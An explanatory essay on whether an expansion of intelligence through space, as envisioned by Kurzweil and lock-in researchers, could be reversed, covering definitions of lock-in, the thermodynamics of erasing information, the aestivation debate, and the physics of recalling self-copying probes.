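# Lock-in and irreversibility in a long-run expansion of intelligence

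## What would it mean to turn the universe into computation, and in what senses could that be irreversible?

Some futurists and philosophers expect intelligence from Earth to spread through space and turn much of the matter it reaches into computing machinery. Physics would limit both its computing and its travel, and such an expansion would raise an older question in economics and ethics about choices that can't be undone. If it went ahead, people alive near its start might determine much about the lives of everyone who came later, perhaps for millions of years. How much they would determine depends on what the expansion consists of and what "irreversible" means.

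### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

The best-known version comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and says each uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next. In the first four, information is held in the structure of atoms and molecules, then in DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, human minds merge with their machines, a transition he calls the Singularity and dates to about 2045. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to provide "an optimal level of computation".

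In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil restates the sixth epoch as turning ordinary matter into computronium, by which he means matter "organized at the ultimate density of computation". He thinks humanity is still in the fourth epoch. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed computronium in 1991 for a more modest purpose, as a programmable material for modelling real objects.

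He expects expansion because computing can grow inwards, by using finer and finer structures of matter, or outwards, by using more matter. In a 2002 talk, *The Intelligent Universe*, he predicts that engineers will push inwards past the scale of molecules until they meet a barrier, and that growth will then turn outwards. He expects intelligence to saturate the Earth and the solar system some time in the 22nd century and then move beyond them. In a 2003 interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, he describes an intelligence that would convert and absorb all the matter and energy it met.

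The universe's computing capacity is limited. In the *Epilogue* to his 2005 book, Kurzweil puts it at about 10^90 calculations per second, compared with his earlier estimate of about 10^26 for all human brains together. He mentions theories that would allow 10^120, which is still finite. Because capacity is finite, one use of matter excludes another, so it makes a difference who chooses first.

Kurzweil leaves open whether the speed of light is a real limit. He calls the prospect of getting round it "highly speculative" and a conjecture, though he thinks there are hints that someone might. His most dramatic figure, that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years, depends on exceeding that limit. In the 2002 talk he supposes that computing capacity grows a thousandfold every decade, so that it multiplies by 10^90 over thirty decades. That is also the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate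 of the number of bits in the universe. But the calculation assumes that the matter is already available and leaves out how anyone would reach it. If nothing can outrun light, the expansion is slow and can only ever fill the reachable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could eventually reach before cosmic expansion carries everything else away.

Kurzweil offers less on why saturation would be good. When an interviewer asked him in 2003 whether the expansion of intelligence was an end in itself, he replied, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself". Elsewhere he appeals to destiny and to the nature of intelligence, which he says always wants wider horizons. Those are claims about what will happen, and someone could accept them and still regret the outcome. He also calls unconverted matter "dumb", yet his first epoch consists of information in atomic structures, and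 in the 2002 talk he calls information "very sacred" and its loss a tragedy. Taking a planet apart would destroy a great deal of information, and neither remark settles how to weigh that loss against the computing the planet could do.

In that talk, Kurzweil first describes a universe already full of intelligence and only then adds that "we'll be able to decide whether we want to continue expanding". He does not know whether "we" would then be many beings, one being or something merged. The order matters for reversibility because, in this account, the deliberation comes after the conversion, when much of what there might have been to deliberate about is gone.

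*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010, and that some independent estimates were much lower. That record covers a few decades of technology, so it gives little guidance about his forecast for the next few centuries. In 2005, Kurzweil also predicted that nanotechnology-based machines would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. Nobody has built one as of 2026, and converting planets into computation would need something like them at least as much as it would need clever software.

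### The assumed sequence

Writers on lock-in mostly don't use the epochs. They assume a simpler sequence, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to rapid growth as AI systems do the research and run the factories. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would bring explosive technological progress and industrial expansion. Both papers were published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

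Industry on that scale would outgrow the Earth and draw on the energy and materials of the solar system. It could then send out small, self-copying probes. MacAskill estimates that launching them at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Each probe would carry an AGI and microscopic general-purpose robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home.

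The last step is converting distant matter into computers, or "computronium". This is part of Kurzweil's claim, but MacAskill's argument does not depend on it. A civilisation might settle a galaxy and leave most of its matter unchanged, or it might stop at an earlier step, since each can fail independently. Lock-in would still matter without computronium, because the question of who holds which stars arises as soon as the probes land.

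### Four kinds of irreversibility

The strictest kind of irreversibility is physical. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not fall. When a log burns, its heat spreads out and can never again do all the work that the log could have done. Stars burn down too, and their light carries free energy, meaning energy that can still do work, into empty space, where nobody can get it back. Computers add to the loss whenever they erase information. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the eventual end of usable resources among the very few things that would stop even an institution with no rivals.

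The second law of thermodynamics forbids only a decrease in total entropy. A refrigerator restores order inside itself by warming the kitchen. Similarly, the law allows someone with spare energy to repair much local damage, though whether they would succeed is a practical question.

A change is practically irreversible if physics allows it to be undone, but undoing it would take too many resources or the change has destroyed the record of how things were. If a civilisation dismantled a planet to make computers, the atoms would all survive, and a richer civilisation could later gather them into a sphere of the right size. But it could not restore the rock strata, the fossils or any life the planet had unless somebody had recorded them first. Fewer changes are irreversible in this sense as wealth and technology grow, and careful record-keeping reduces the number further.

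Distance produces a causal kind of irreversibility, in which no signal can arrive in time to make a difference. An order to turn back travels only slightly faster than a probe that left at nearly the speed of light, so it may arrive long after the probe has landed and started to build. For sufficiently distant targets, it never arrives. Kurzweil's open question therefore affects more than the timetable. If there were shortcuts through space, a recall order might use them too, which would weaken causal irreversibility.

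Strategic irreversibility depends on who holds power. A founder with most of a company's votes can stop the other shareholders from unwinding a merger they all regret, even if the law permits the reversal and the money is available. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar case in space, in which a dominant institution watches everyone else closely enough to keep them from leaving its domain to colonise uninhabited regions. Colonisation is still physically possible, but only the institution can reverse the situation, by deciding to let people leave.

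One event can be irreversible in several of these senses, and the remedies differ. Better records would not bring a probe back within reach, and a faster signal would not help people whose rulers refuse to send it.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is a separate idea from irreversibility, though the two terms often appear together. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses "lock-in" for the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". That is close to ordinary usage, but it leaves open who would find the change impossible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use the definition because applying it requires saying which agents count and what options each of them has. That is hard to do when somebody has created some of the agents to dislike certain changes.

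Their own definition is based on probabilities instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some time if it was notably uncertain beforehand and much less so afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities still have any real chance. Human extinction is one of their examples. Another is many independent waves of colonists leaving in different directions, if that makes coordination between them permanently infeasible.

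Finnveden and colleagues imagine a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance. Lock-in happens when this observer becomes less uncertain about the future. One person's uncertainty doesn't work as the measure because it can fall without the world becoming more locked in, as when a historian opens a sealed treaty and learns its terms.

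MacAskill thinks this is the best definition he knows of, but also that it is vague, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers the term persistent path-dependence, for an effect that could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and changes how good one expects the future to be, even the very distant future. Society may keep changing throughout. For example, if either the United States or China became the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence, its form of government might change dramatically over the centuries, but which of them had won could still matter to the far future.

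The differences are clear when rulers could change course but almost certainly never will. For example, a council might govern all of settled space under a constitution it could repeal tomorrow by a vote. Its members choose successors who agree with them, nobody has the force to overrule them, and the hyper-informed observer puts the chance of repeal over the next million years at one in a million.

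On Ord's wording, whether the constitution is locked in depends on whose position one takes, since the council could change things immediately but its subjects would find change almost impossible. On the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give, the constitution became locked in when the council won power, provided that other groups with other constitutions might have won instead. MacAskill regards cases like this as among the central ones that the term ought to capture, and he complains that definitions based on the impossibility of escape miss them. His own test has a third condition, which concerns value. The council's victory would fail that condition if the rival constitutions had looked equally good in expectation, even though it would fix a great deal.

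Ord's wording looks better if the story changes slightly. Suppose that every group with a chance of winning would have written the same constitution. Then the outcome was never in much doubt, so uncertainty did not drop and there was no path-dependence, although the council's subjects are as stuck as before. Or suppose that the council reached its constitution after centuries of open argument and would still listen to a new objection, but will very probably never hear one that changes its mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish this council from one that rashly fixed its first guess. A definition in terms of probability is easier to apply, since it needs no list of agents and their options, but it leaves out whether anyone could still change course if they found a reason to.

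So neither irreversibility nor lock-in implies the other. Burning the log was irreversible, but it settled nothing important about the long-run future. The council's constitution is locked in, even though a single vote would undo it.

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. It depends on whether the holder of the choice would act on what they learned. The council's power of repeal therefore has very little option value, because the council will almost certainly never use it.

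## Could matter that has been turned into computers be turned back?

If a civilisation turned the Earth into computers, its descendants would lose the old arrangement of the atoms, any unrecorded information about the planet's past, and the free energy used to build and run the machines. A civilisation with enough resources could restore the arrangement, at least roughly, but recovering the information or replacing the energy would be much harder.

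### Rebuilding the planet

To take a planet apart, someone has to lift each piece of it out of the gravity of all the rest. For a ball of uniform density, the energy this takes is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms and a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^32 joules. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10^26 joules every second, so the bill comes to about a week of the Sun's output. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the Earth's core is denser than its crust.)

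Putting the pieces back together needs little extra energy, because gravity pulls them in and releases the energy that was used to separate them. If the pieces fall freely, that energy becomes heat, nearly 40 million joules for every kilogram, which is more than enough to vaporise rock. A bare ball of the Earth's size, radiating at room temperature with no sunlight falling on it, would take about 30 million years to lose that much heat. To finish sooner, builders could lower the pieces slowly, use their weight to drive generators, and radiate the leftover heat from somewhere else.

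Putting individual atoms in chosen places would also take little energy, at least in theory. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, estimates that the Earth could hold 1.4 × 10^50 bits at one bit per atom. Setting one bit in every atom, at the lowest energy that physics allows at room temperature, would use about 17 minutes of the Sun's output. Specifying an atom's position takes many bits, and real machines waste most of their energy, but even a thousandfold increase would bring the total to only about 12 days. A civilisation with enough energy to dismantle the Earth would therefore have enough to assemble another rocky planet with oceans, but it might not know where the original atoms had been.

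This assumes that the atoms still exist, which may not be true if the civilisation used some of them as fuel. Gurses lists fusion, which converts about 0.7 per cent of the mass of its hydrogen fuel into energy, and the evaporation of black holes, which converts all of their mass. Matter converted into energy won't come back, although rock from elsewhere could replace it.

### What nobody recorded

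Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM who did much of the early work on the physics of computing, calls a step in a computation logically reversible if the later state is enough to work out the earlier one (*Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, 2003). Copying a number onto blank memory is reversible. So is erasing one of two identical copies, because it can be restored from the other. But a step loses information if two different earlier states lead to the same later state, because nobody can tell from the result which one the step started from.

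Dismantling a planet merges histories in this way on an enormous scale. Two Earths might differ only in which extinct animals lie in a bed of rock that nobody has dug up. If engineers turned both Earths into identical computers, nobody could tell from the computers which animals had been in the rock.

The laws of motion for a closed system work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so a trace of each fossil would survive at the finest level, in the exact motions of the dust and in the pattern of heat and light that the demolition gave off. Nobody could collect and read all of these traces, and some would be leaving at the speed of light. The loss is therefore practically irreversible from the start, and it becomes causally irreversible once the light is too far away for anyone to catch.

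The same goes for an ecosystem that nobody has studied or a language that nobody has written down. Later engineers could make a plausible forest, perhaps using DNA from related species that survived elsewhere, but they would have no way to check whether it matched the original.

The civilisation could not record everything in full atomic detail before converting it. If a storage device held one bit per atom, it would have to be as massive as the Earth to store even one bit about each of the Earth's atoms. Gurses estimates that humanity now stores about 10^23 bits, which is about 10^27 times less than that record would require. Most of the planet would compress well, however, since much of it is repetitive crystal and hot metal, and few people would care about the exact position of every iron atom in the core. A sensible archive would record living things, cultures and sediments in fine detail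 and the deep interior coarsely.

That makes the archive selective, and whoever makes the selection limits the questions that later people can answer. Nineteenth-century collectors kept the skins of animals that have since died out, not knowing that the skins contained DNA. Biologists later read some of it. If the collectors had made careful drawings and thrown the skins away, they would have recorded everything they thought was important and lost the DNA. People can use an original to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was stored, which is a good reason to keep some originals even when the archive looks complete.

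A perfect record of a forest would allow someone to build a copy, but the animals in the original would have died, and the forest would have missed whatever it would have evolved into in the meantime. Whether that matters depends on what was valuable about the forest. The copy might satisfy someone who cares about there being forests of that kind, but someone who cares about a living thing's unbroken history would regard it as a replica, however accurate the scan.

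### The price of erasing a bit

Neither wealth nor records can restore free energy once it has been used, so it matters how much computers have to use. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that any machine must use a minimum amount of free energy to erase information. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy can't fall, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much. If that rise occurs in surroundings at temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

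Gurses gives the minimum energy as 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin (K), about room temperature. At 2.7 K it is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, about 110 times less. That is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation from the early universe that fills space. Refrigerating the computer doesn't lower the minimum, which depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. By Gurses's figures, a fast logic gate in 2023 used more than 200,000 times the room-temperature minimum each time it switched.

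Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, but colder radiators have to be much larger to shed the same heat. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, calculates that radiating one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 K, but 425 square metres at 12 K. He expects mature civilisations to accept this and spread thin sheets of computing machinery through the cold outskirts of planetary systems, using the small icy and rocky bodies there as material. If he's right, a civilisation short of energy might have little reason to dismantle the Earth. He also discusses an opposing analysis by Wright, in which mass is the scarce resource and the best place for a small computer is close to the star. Garrett thinks nobody can know in advance whether a real civilisation would be short of energy or mass.

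Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and much of computing can be done without erasing. If a register contains 5 and a machine adds 3, the register contains 8, and anyone who still has the 3 can subtract it to get the 5 back. Bennett shows that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as steps like this, provided the machine keeps a copy of its input. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the earlier steps backwards to clear the intermediate results. In principle, a slow enough machine could do this using almost no free energy, because the energy it uses is lost to friction, which falls as the machine takes longer over each step.

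Errors prevent a reversible computer from running indefinitely without using energy. Heat or quantum tunnelling occasionally flips a bit. An error-correcting code can find the bit and flip it back, but this leaves a record of which bit went wrong. That record is random, so running the program backwards won't clear it. The machine can move it into spare memory for a while, but eventually it has to erase that memory, which takes the full amount of energy that erasure requires. It also needs a supply of blank memory for new results. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that even a civilisation at the limits of physics would have to use some free energy, if only to keep its data intact. Error correction, which some writers also see as a way to preserve values for millions of years, therefore needs a continuing supply of energy.

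Norton (2019), in *A Hot Mess*, argues that the case for Landauer's principle misuses the formula for entropy. The formula applies to a system that wanders among its possible states, but a working memory stays in one definite state, and erasing it only moves it to another. On his view, the entropy comes from a step in the usual erasure procedure that removes the barrier holding the bit in place and lets it wander. Norton also argues that the principle leaves out a larger source of entropy. At the molecular scale, random fluctuations can undo any process. For each step to be twenty times more likely to finish than to reverse, a machine has to create about 3k of entropy, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2, even if the step erases nothing.

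Bennett had replied in 2003 to an earlier version of the first objection, by Norton and John Earman. He grants that the principle is in a sense just the second law of thermodynamics restated, and that erasing data one already knows is wasteful. But he says that a procedure able to reset either of two states merges two histories, and that it therefore gives off heat even when only one of the states could have come up. As some experimental support for the figure of kT ln 2, Gurses cites a test in which Bérut and colleagues moved a microscopic bead into one of two wells. The heat released came close to that figure as they slowed the operation down. The test used a procedure of the kind that Norton criticises, though, so it doesn't rule out one that gives off less heat.

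Neither of Norton's arguments gives much reason to think we could get free energy back. If he's right about fluctuations, computers would use it up faster than Landauer's limit suggests.

### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this might explain why astronomers see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have already gathered their resources and be waiting for the universe to get colder. They call this aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through a hot summer.

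Waiting appears to allow far more computation. The microwave background cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. The universe will get no colder than that, because the cosmic horizon in an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation at that temperature. The sky would then be about 10^30 times colder than it is now, so each joule would erase about 10^30 times as many bits. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computation than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe could today.

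Sandberg and colleagues accept that no civilisation would get the full 10^30-fold gain. Near the final temperature, even a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit. They think 10^-8 K is a more realistic working temperature, since below it most errors come from quantum tunnelling and further cooling helps less. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. By the same proportional rule, each joule would then support about 270 million times as much computation as it does now, which is much less than 10^30 but still enough to make staying dormant until then worthwhile.

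If this argument is right, early conversion is terrible for later generations, because each bit erased now uses energy that could have erased hundreds of millions of bits later, or vastly more. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think the argument wrongly assumes that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the microwave background. The universe today contains many things that are less disordered than they could be, and these can absorb the entropy instead.

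They argue that the resource a civilisation really uses up is negentropy, the gap between how disordered its resources are and how disordered they could become. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, at any temperature and at any time. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, applies the same measure to existing machines, restating the minimum needed to run a neural network in terms of negentropy on the grounds that it is more universal than energy.

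An example with two blocks of metal makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose each block takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, and one is at 400 K and the other at 100 K. A perfect engine runs on the temperature difference and powers a device that erases bits, and all the waste heat goes into the cooler block. The engine stops when both blocks reach 250 K. By then the device has erased about 5 × 10^25 bits, a number that doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky.

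The blocks also contain as much energy as before, and that energy will determine how many bits they can erase once the sky is cold. With perfect insulation, and with the constant heat capacity that Bennett and colleagues assume in their model, they could erase about 2 × 10^58 bits at the final temperature of the universe. Erasing 5 × 10^25 bits early has reduced this total by exactly that number. But if the owner had instead run the engine on the temperature difference between the blocks and today's sky, letting the blocks cool to the sky's temperature, they would have erased about 2 × 10^28 bits and given up nearly all of the 2 × 10^58.

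Both papers agree that losing heat to today's sky is a terrible waste, and Bennett and colleagues deny only that computing now requires losing it. They argue that a civilisation has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from losing negentropy by itself, and has used up every difference within it. It would then do better to wait for the sky to finish cooling and run an engine once than to run the engine every time the sky cooled a little. Running it in such small steps would gain almost nothing, because halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but cuts the yield of each to a quarter.

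Hanson argues in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* (2019), a blog post, that using negentropy one already has carries no "penalty for early withdrawal". He thinks running computers slowly has an advantage because it reduces friction, but he sees this as a reason to start as soon as possible.

Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about the thermodynamics: the 10^30 figure is not a general penalty for computing early. But their model treats the sky as an infinite heat sink and ignores the size of atoms, the slowness of cooling in a nearly empty universe and the limits of insulation. They concede that in a more realistic model the reason to wait might disappear even after all the matter has reached one temperature. Their conclusion also depends on a civilisation retaining its waste heat, which would require near-perfect machinery. The computers that Gurses and Garrett describe radiate their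 waste heat into space, and any stored fuel they burned would support far less computing than the same fuel would in a colder universe.

### What early conversion takes from later generations

The total amount of irreversible computing that can ever be done is probably finite. *Universal Limits on Computation* derives a limit from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which restricts the energy and space available to each observer. Gurses puts the maximum for one such region at about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations. Anything an early generation uses therefore reduces what later ones can have, though with careful machinery each irreversible operation performed early leaves only one fewer for later.

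Starlight is different because little of it can be saved for later generations. A star shines whether or not anyone uses its light, and Garrett notes that chemical storage holds at most about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, a battery as massive as the Earth would be full after about 16 hours of the Sun's output. A civilisation that ran its computers on starlight would mostly be using free energy that would otherwise be lost to space. Its descendants would have much less reason to complain than if it had burned fuel that could have been saved for them.

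Leaving the stars alone also wastes some energy, although perhaps not much. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light over its lifetime. For a civilisation that could turn any matter into energy, for instance with black holes, this would be a trivial loss. If it could only use fusion, the loss would be more serious, because fusion releases only about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy and the star would have used up about a tenth of that. How much these losses count against a year's delay depends on what the civilisation might learn by waiting.

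Both sides of the aestivation dispute give a civilisation reasons to take control of matter early, even matter it has no immediate plans to use. A sleeping civilisation would need to guard its resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines behind to stop invaders, young civilisations and its own impatient members from using up those resources, and they suggest the machines might enforce a ban on anyone else's self-copying probes.

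Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe adds to the incentive to seize as much of it as possible, because even matter with no free energy left would be useful. A civilisation could use such matter to build a large insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. As the sky kept cooling, the inside of the box would stay warmer, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. Each new box would provide another place to put entropy without losing it to the sky, so the civilisation could repeat this until it ran out of matter.

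Taking control of a planet need not destroy anything on it. The fossils would still be there, and a later generation might decide to leave them alone. But a guardian who wanted to save all the free energy for later generations would have to put out the stars and kill the forests, because stars use free energy to shine and forests use it to grow. A civilisation that wanted to pass on a living planet would therefore have to accept some waste. Bennett and colleagues end by hoping, perhaps not entirely seriously, that a powerful civilisation would keep a few stars and supernovae going as public art.

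## Could an expansion be stopped or recalled once it has begun?

Until the first probe leaves, people can stop an expansion by switching off machines in their own solar system. After that, they have to get a message to probes moving away at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the probes have to obey it. Their chances of success depend on how fast the probes travel, how far they are going and what the builders put in them.

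In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a launch in enough detail to quantify this. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large, old universe. If humans could soon start settling every galaxy within reach, aliens in millions of galaxies could have done so long ago, and some should be here.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

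Armstrong and Sandberg ask what known physics allows and what a later civilisation could plausibly build, but don't say when it could do so. They assume people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task humans can perform.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Machines use the power to mine rock, throw it into space and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which beam back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the planet is suitable material, that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Every batch adds to the power supply, so the work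 speeds up exponentially. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years. Anyone who wanted to stop the project would therefore see a mostly intact planet for about the first 27 years.

The collectors then power launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns or lasers, which stay behind so that the probes don't need fuel to set off. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg choose 30 grams for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

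There is no launcher at the other end, so the probe has to carry a rocket to slow itself down. It also has to survive the dust between galaxies. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at lower speeds. The last column of the table shows how long the launch would take if it used all the collectors' power.

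| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Farthest reach, in light-years | Galaxies reached | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years. On arrival, each replicator would dismantle a planet, build its own collectors and send probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

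Almost all of this depends on untested engineering. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, or one that still works after a billion years in space. The fastest spacecraft yet, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 0.06 per cent of the speed of light. Large errors in the assumptions would make little difference to the Mercury timetable, because exponential growth makes up for a slow start, but they would matter much more for the flight between galaxies. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80 per cent of light speed would take a probe of 208 grams with antimatter, 13.6 tonnes with fusion and 32 million tonnes with fission.

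Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. The number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with dust density. If there were ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would each need hundreds of trillions of probes, and Armstrong and Sandberg think even leaving the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become problematic.

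### Chasing a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at speed βc, where c is the speed of light and β is less than 1, and people at home send an order to stop T years later. The probe is βct away t years after launch. The order travels at c, so it has covered c(t − T). It reaches the probe when the two distances are equal, at t = T/(1 − β).

The order can also reach a target before the probe does if it leaves soon enough. If the target is D light-years away, the probe takes D/β years and the order takes D years, so people at home have D(1 − β)/β years after the launch to send the order. The table gives the catch-up time for an order sent 100 years after the launch, and the time available for a star 1,000 light-years away and for the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away.

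| Probe speed (β) | Order sent 100 years late catches the probe | Distance from home by then | Time to change course: star at 1,000 light-years | Time to change course: Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 years after launch | 100 light-years | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.8 | 500 years after launch | 400 light-years | 250 years | 625,000 years |
| 0.99 | 10,000 years after launch | 9,900 light-years | 10 years | 25,000 years |

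The nearest targets are therefore the hardest to save. If a probe leaves for a star 10 light-years away at 99 per cent of light speed, an order travelling at light speed must be sent within 37 days to get there first. An order sent a century after the probe would reach a star 1,000 light-years away about 90 years too late. By Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, 90 years is more than enough time to take a planet like Mercury apart and launch new probes. The order could still stop further building, but any unrecorded history of the planet would be lost.

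Even an order that arrived in time wouldn't bring back Armstrong and Sandberg's fast probe, which has only enough fuel to stop once. To stop, fly back at the same speed and stop again, its launch mass would have to be about 36 tonnes instead of 3.2 kilograms. In practice, recalling a probe in flight would mean instructing it not to copy itself when it landed.

A probe might not receive a message telling it to stop until it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg pack each probe into a cross-section of one square centimetre during the flight to avoid dust, and the number of copies needed grows exponentially with this area. They calculate that the farthest galaxies require 31 copies, which they round up to 40, but an antenna that doubled the area would raise the 31 to more than 900. A probe like theirs would probably have to keep its antenna folded away during the flight and check for messages on arrival.

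### The cosmic horizon

The calculation so far assumes that space is static, which is accurate enough within a galaxy but not over billions of light-years, because the universe is expanding. Gravity holds the Local Group together, but the distances to galaxies outside it are growing and will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

Cosmologists often deal with this by giving every distance as it is today, as if on a map that stretches along with space. On this map, light slows down. Once space has doubled in size, light covers half as much of the map in a year as it does now. Light leaving today would cross about 8 billion light-years of the map while space doubled once, about 4 billion during the next doubling, then about 2 billion, and so on. However long it travels, it never gets beyond about 16.5 billion light-years (Ord, 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*).

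This limit is the cosmic event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still inside it.

The horizon moves inwards on the map by about one light-year each year, and about three galaxies a year pass out of reach. A signal sent T years from now will therefore fall about T light-years short of today's horizon. If a probe left today for a galaxy at the edge and we sent an order to stop a century later, the order would keep getting closer to that galaxy on the map but would never arrive.

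However, a century's delay puts only about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies beyond the reach of an order, and a probe could get to those only by averaging more than 99.9999994 per cent of the speed of light. Even an order sent 2 billion years from now would eventually cover about 14.5 billion light-years on the map. That is farther than any of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could go, because they coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. The horizon would block an order only if the probes were extraordinarily fast or the order was sent billions of years late.

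The expansion of the universe is a much greater obstacle to messages coming back than to messages going out. People at home who wanted to stop a colony because of something it had done would first have to hear about it. Ord calculates that even a craft moving at the speed of light could go only about 8.2 billion light-years and still return.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, extends this to longer exchanges. By his figures, light can still cover 16.6 billion light-years. In the time a probe takes to reach a galaxy at distance R, travelling at a fraction v of light speed, light could cover R/v. Each message between the colony and home then covers another R, so they can exchange n messages only if R/v + nR is at most 16.6 billion light-years. This is possible in a share 1/(1 + nv)³ of the final volume.

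If the expansion averages half the speed of light, colonies in about 30 per cent of the final volume can get a message home after they are founded. At 80 per cent of light speed the share is 17 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 13 per cent. The share that can also receive a reply is about 12, 6 and 4 per cent, respectively. Watching the colonies and correcting those that go wrong would therefore fail across most of a fast expansion, even though a general order to stop, sent soon after the launch, could reach nearly all of it.

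Colonies in nearby galaxies would have much more time to exchange messages with the Milky Way. Olson calculates that a colony in NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages before cosmic expansion separated them. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years, the number is about 70. Cosmic expansion doesn't limit the number of messages within the Local Group.

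These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays at a constant density. Ord notes that if it thinned out quickly enough, there would be no horizon, and an order could eventually reach any galaxy. If it grew denser, the universe's expansion might tear apart galaxies and even atoms within a finite time. The measurements he cites fit a constant density to within about 10 per cent, but he thinks the alternatives are still possible.

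### Probes that need permission

Designers could avoid the chase by building probes that stop unless someone tells them to continue. A probe might shut down on a set date unless it had received a renewal by then. Or it might land, build only a receiver, and wait for instructions.

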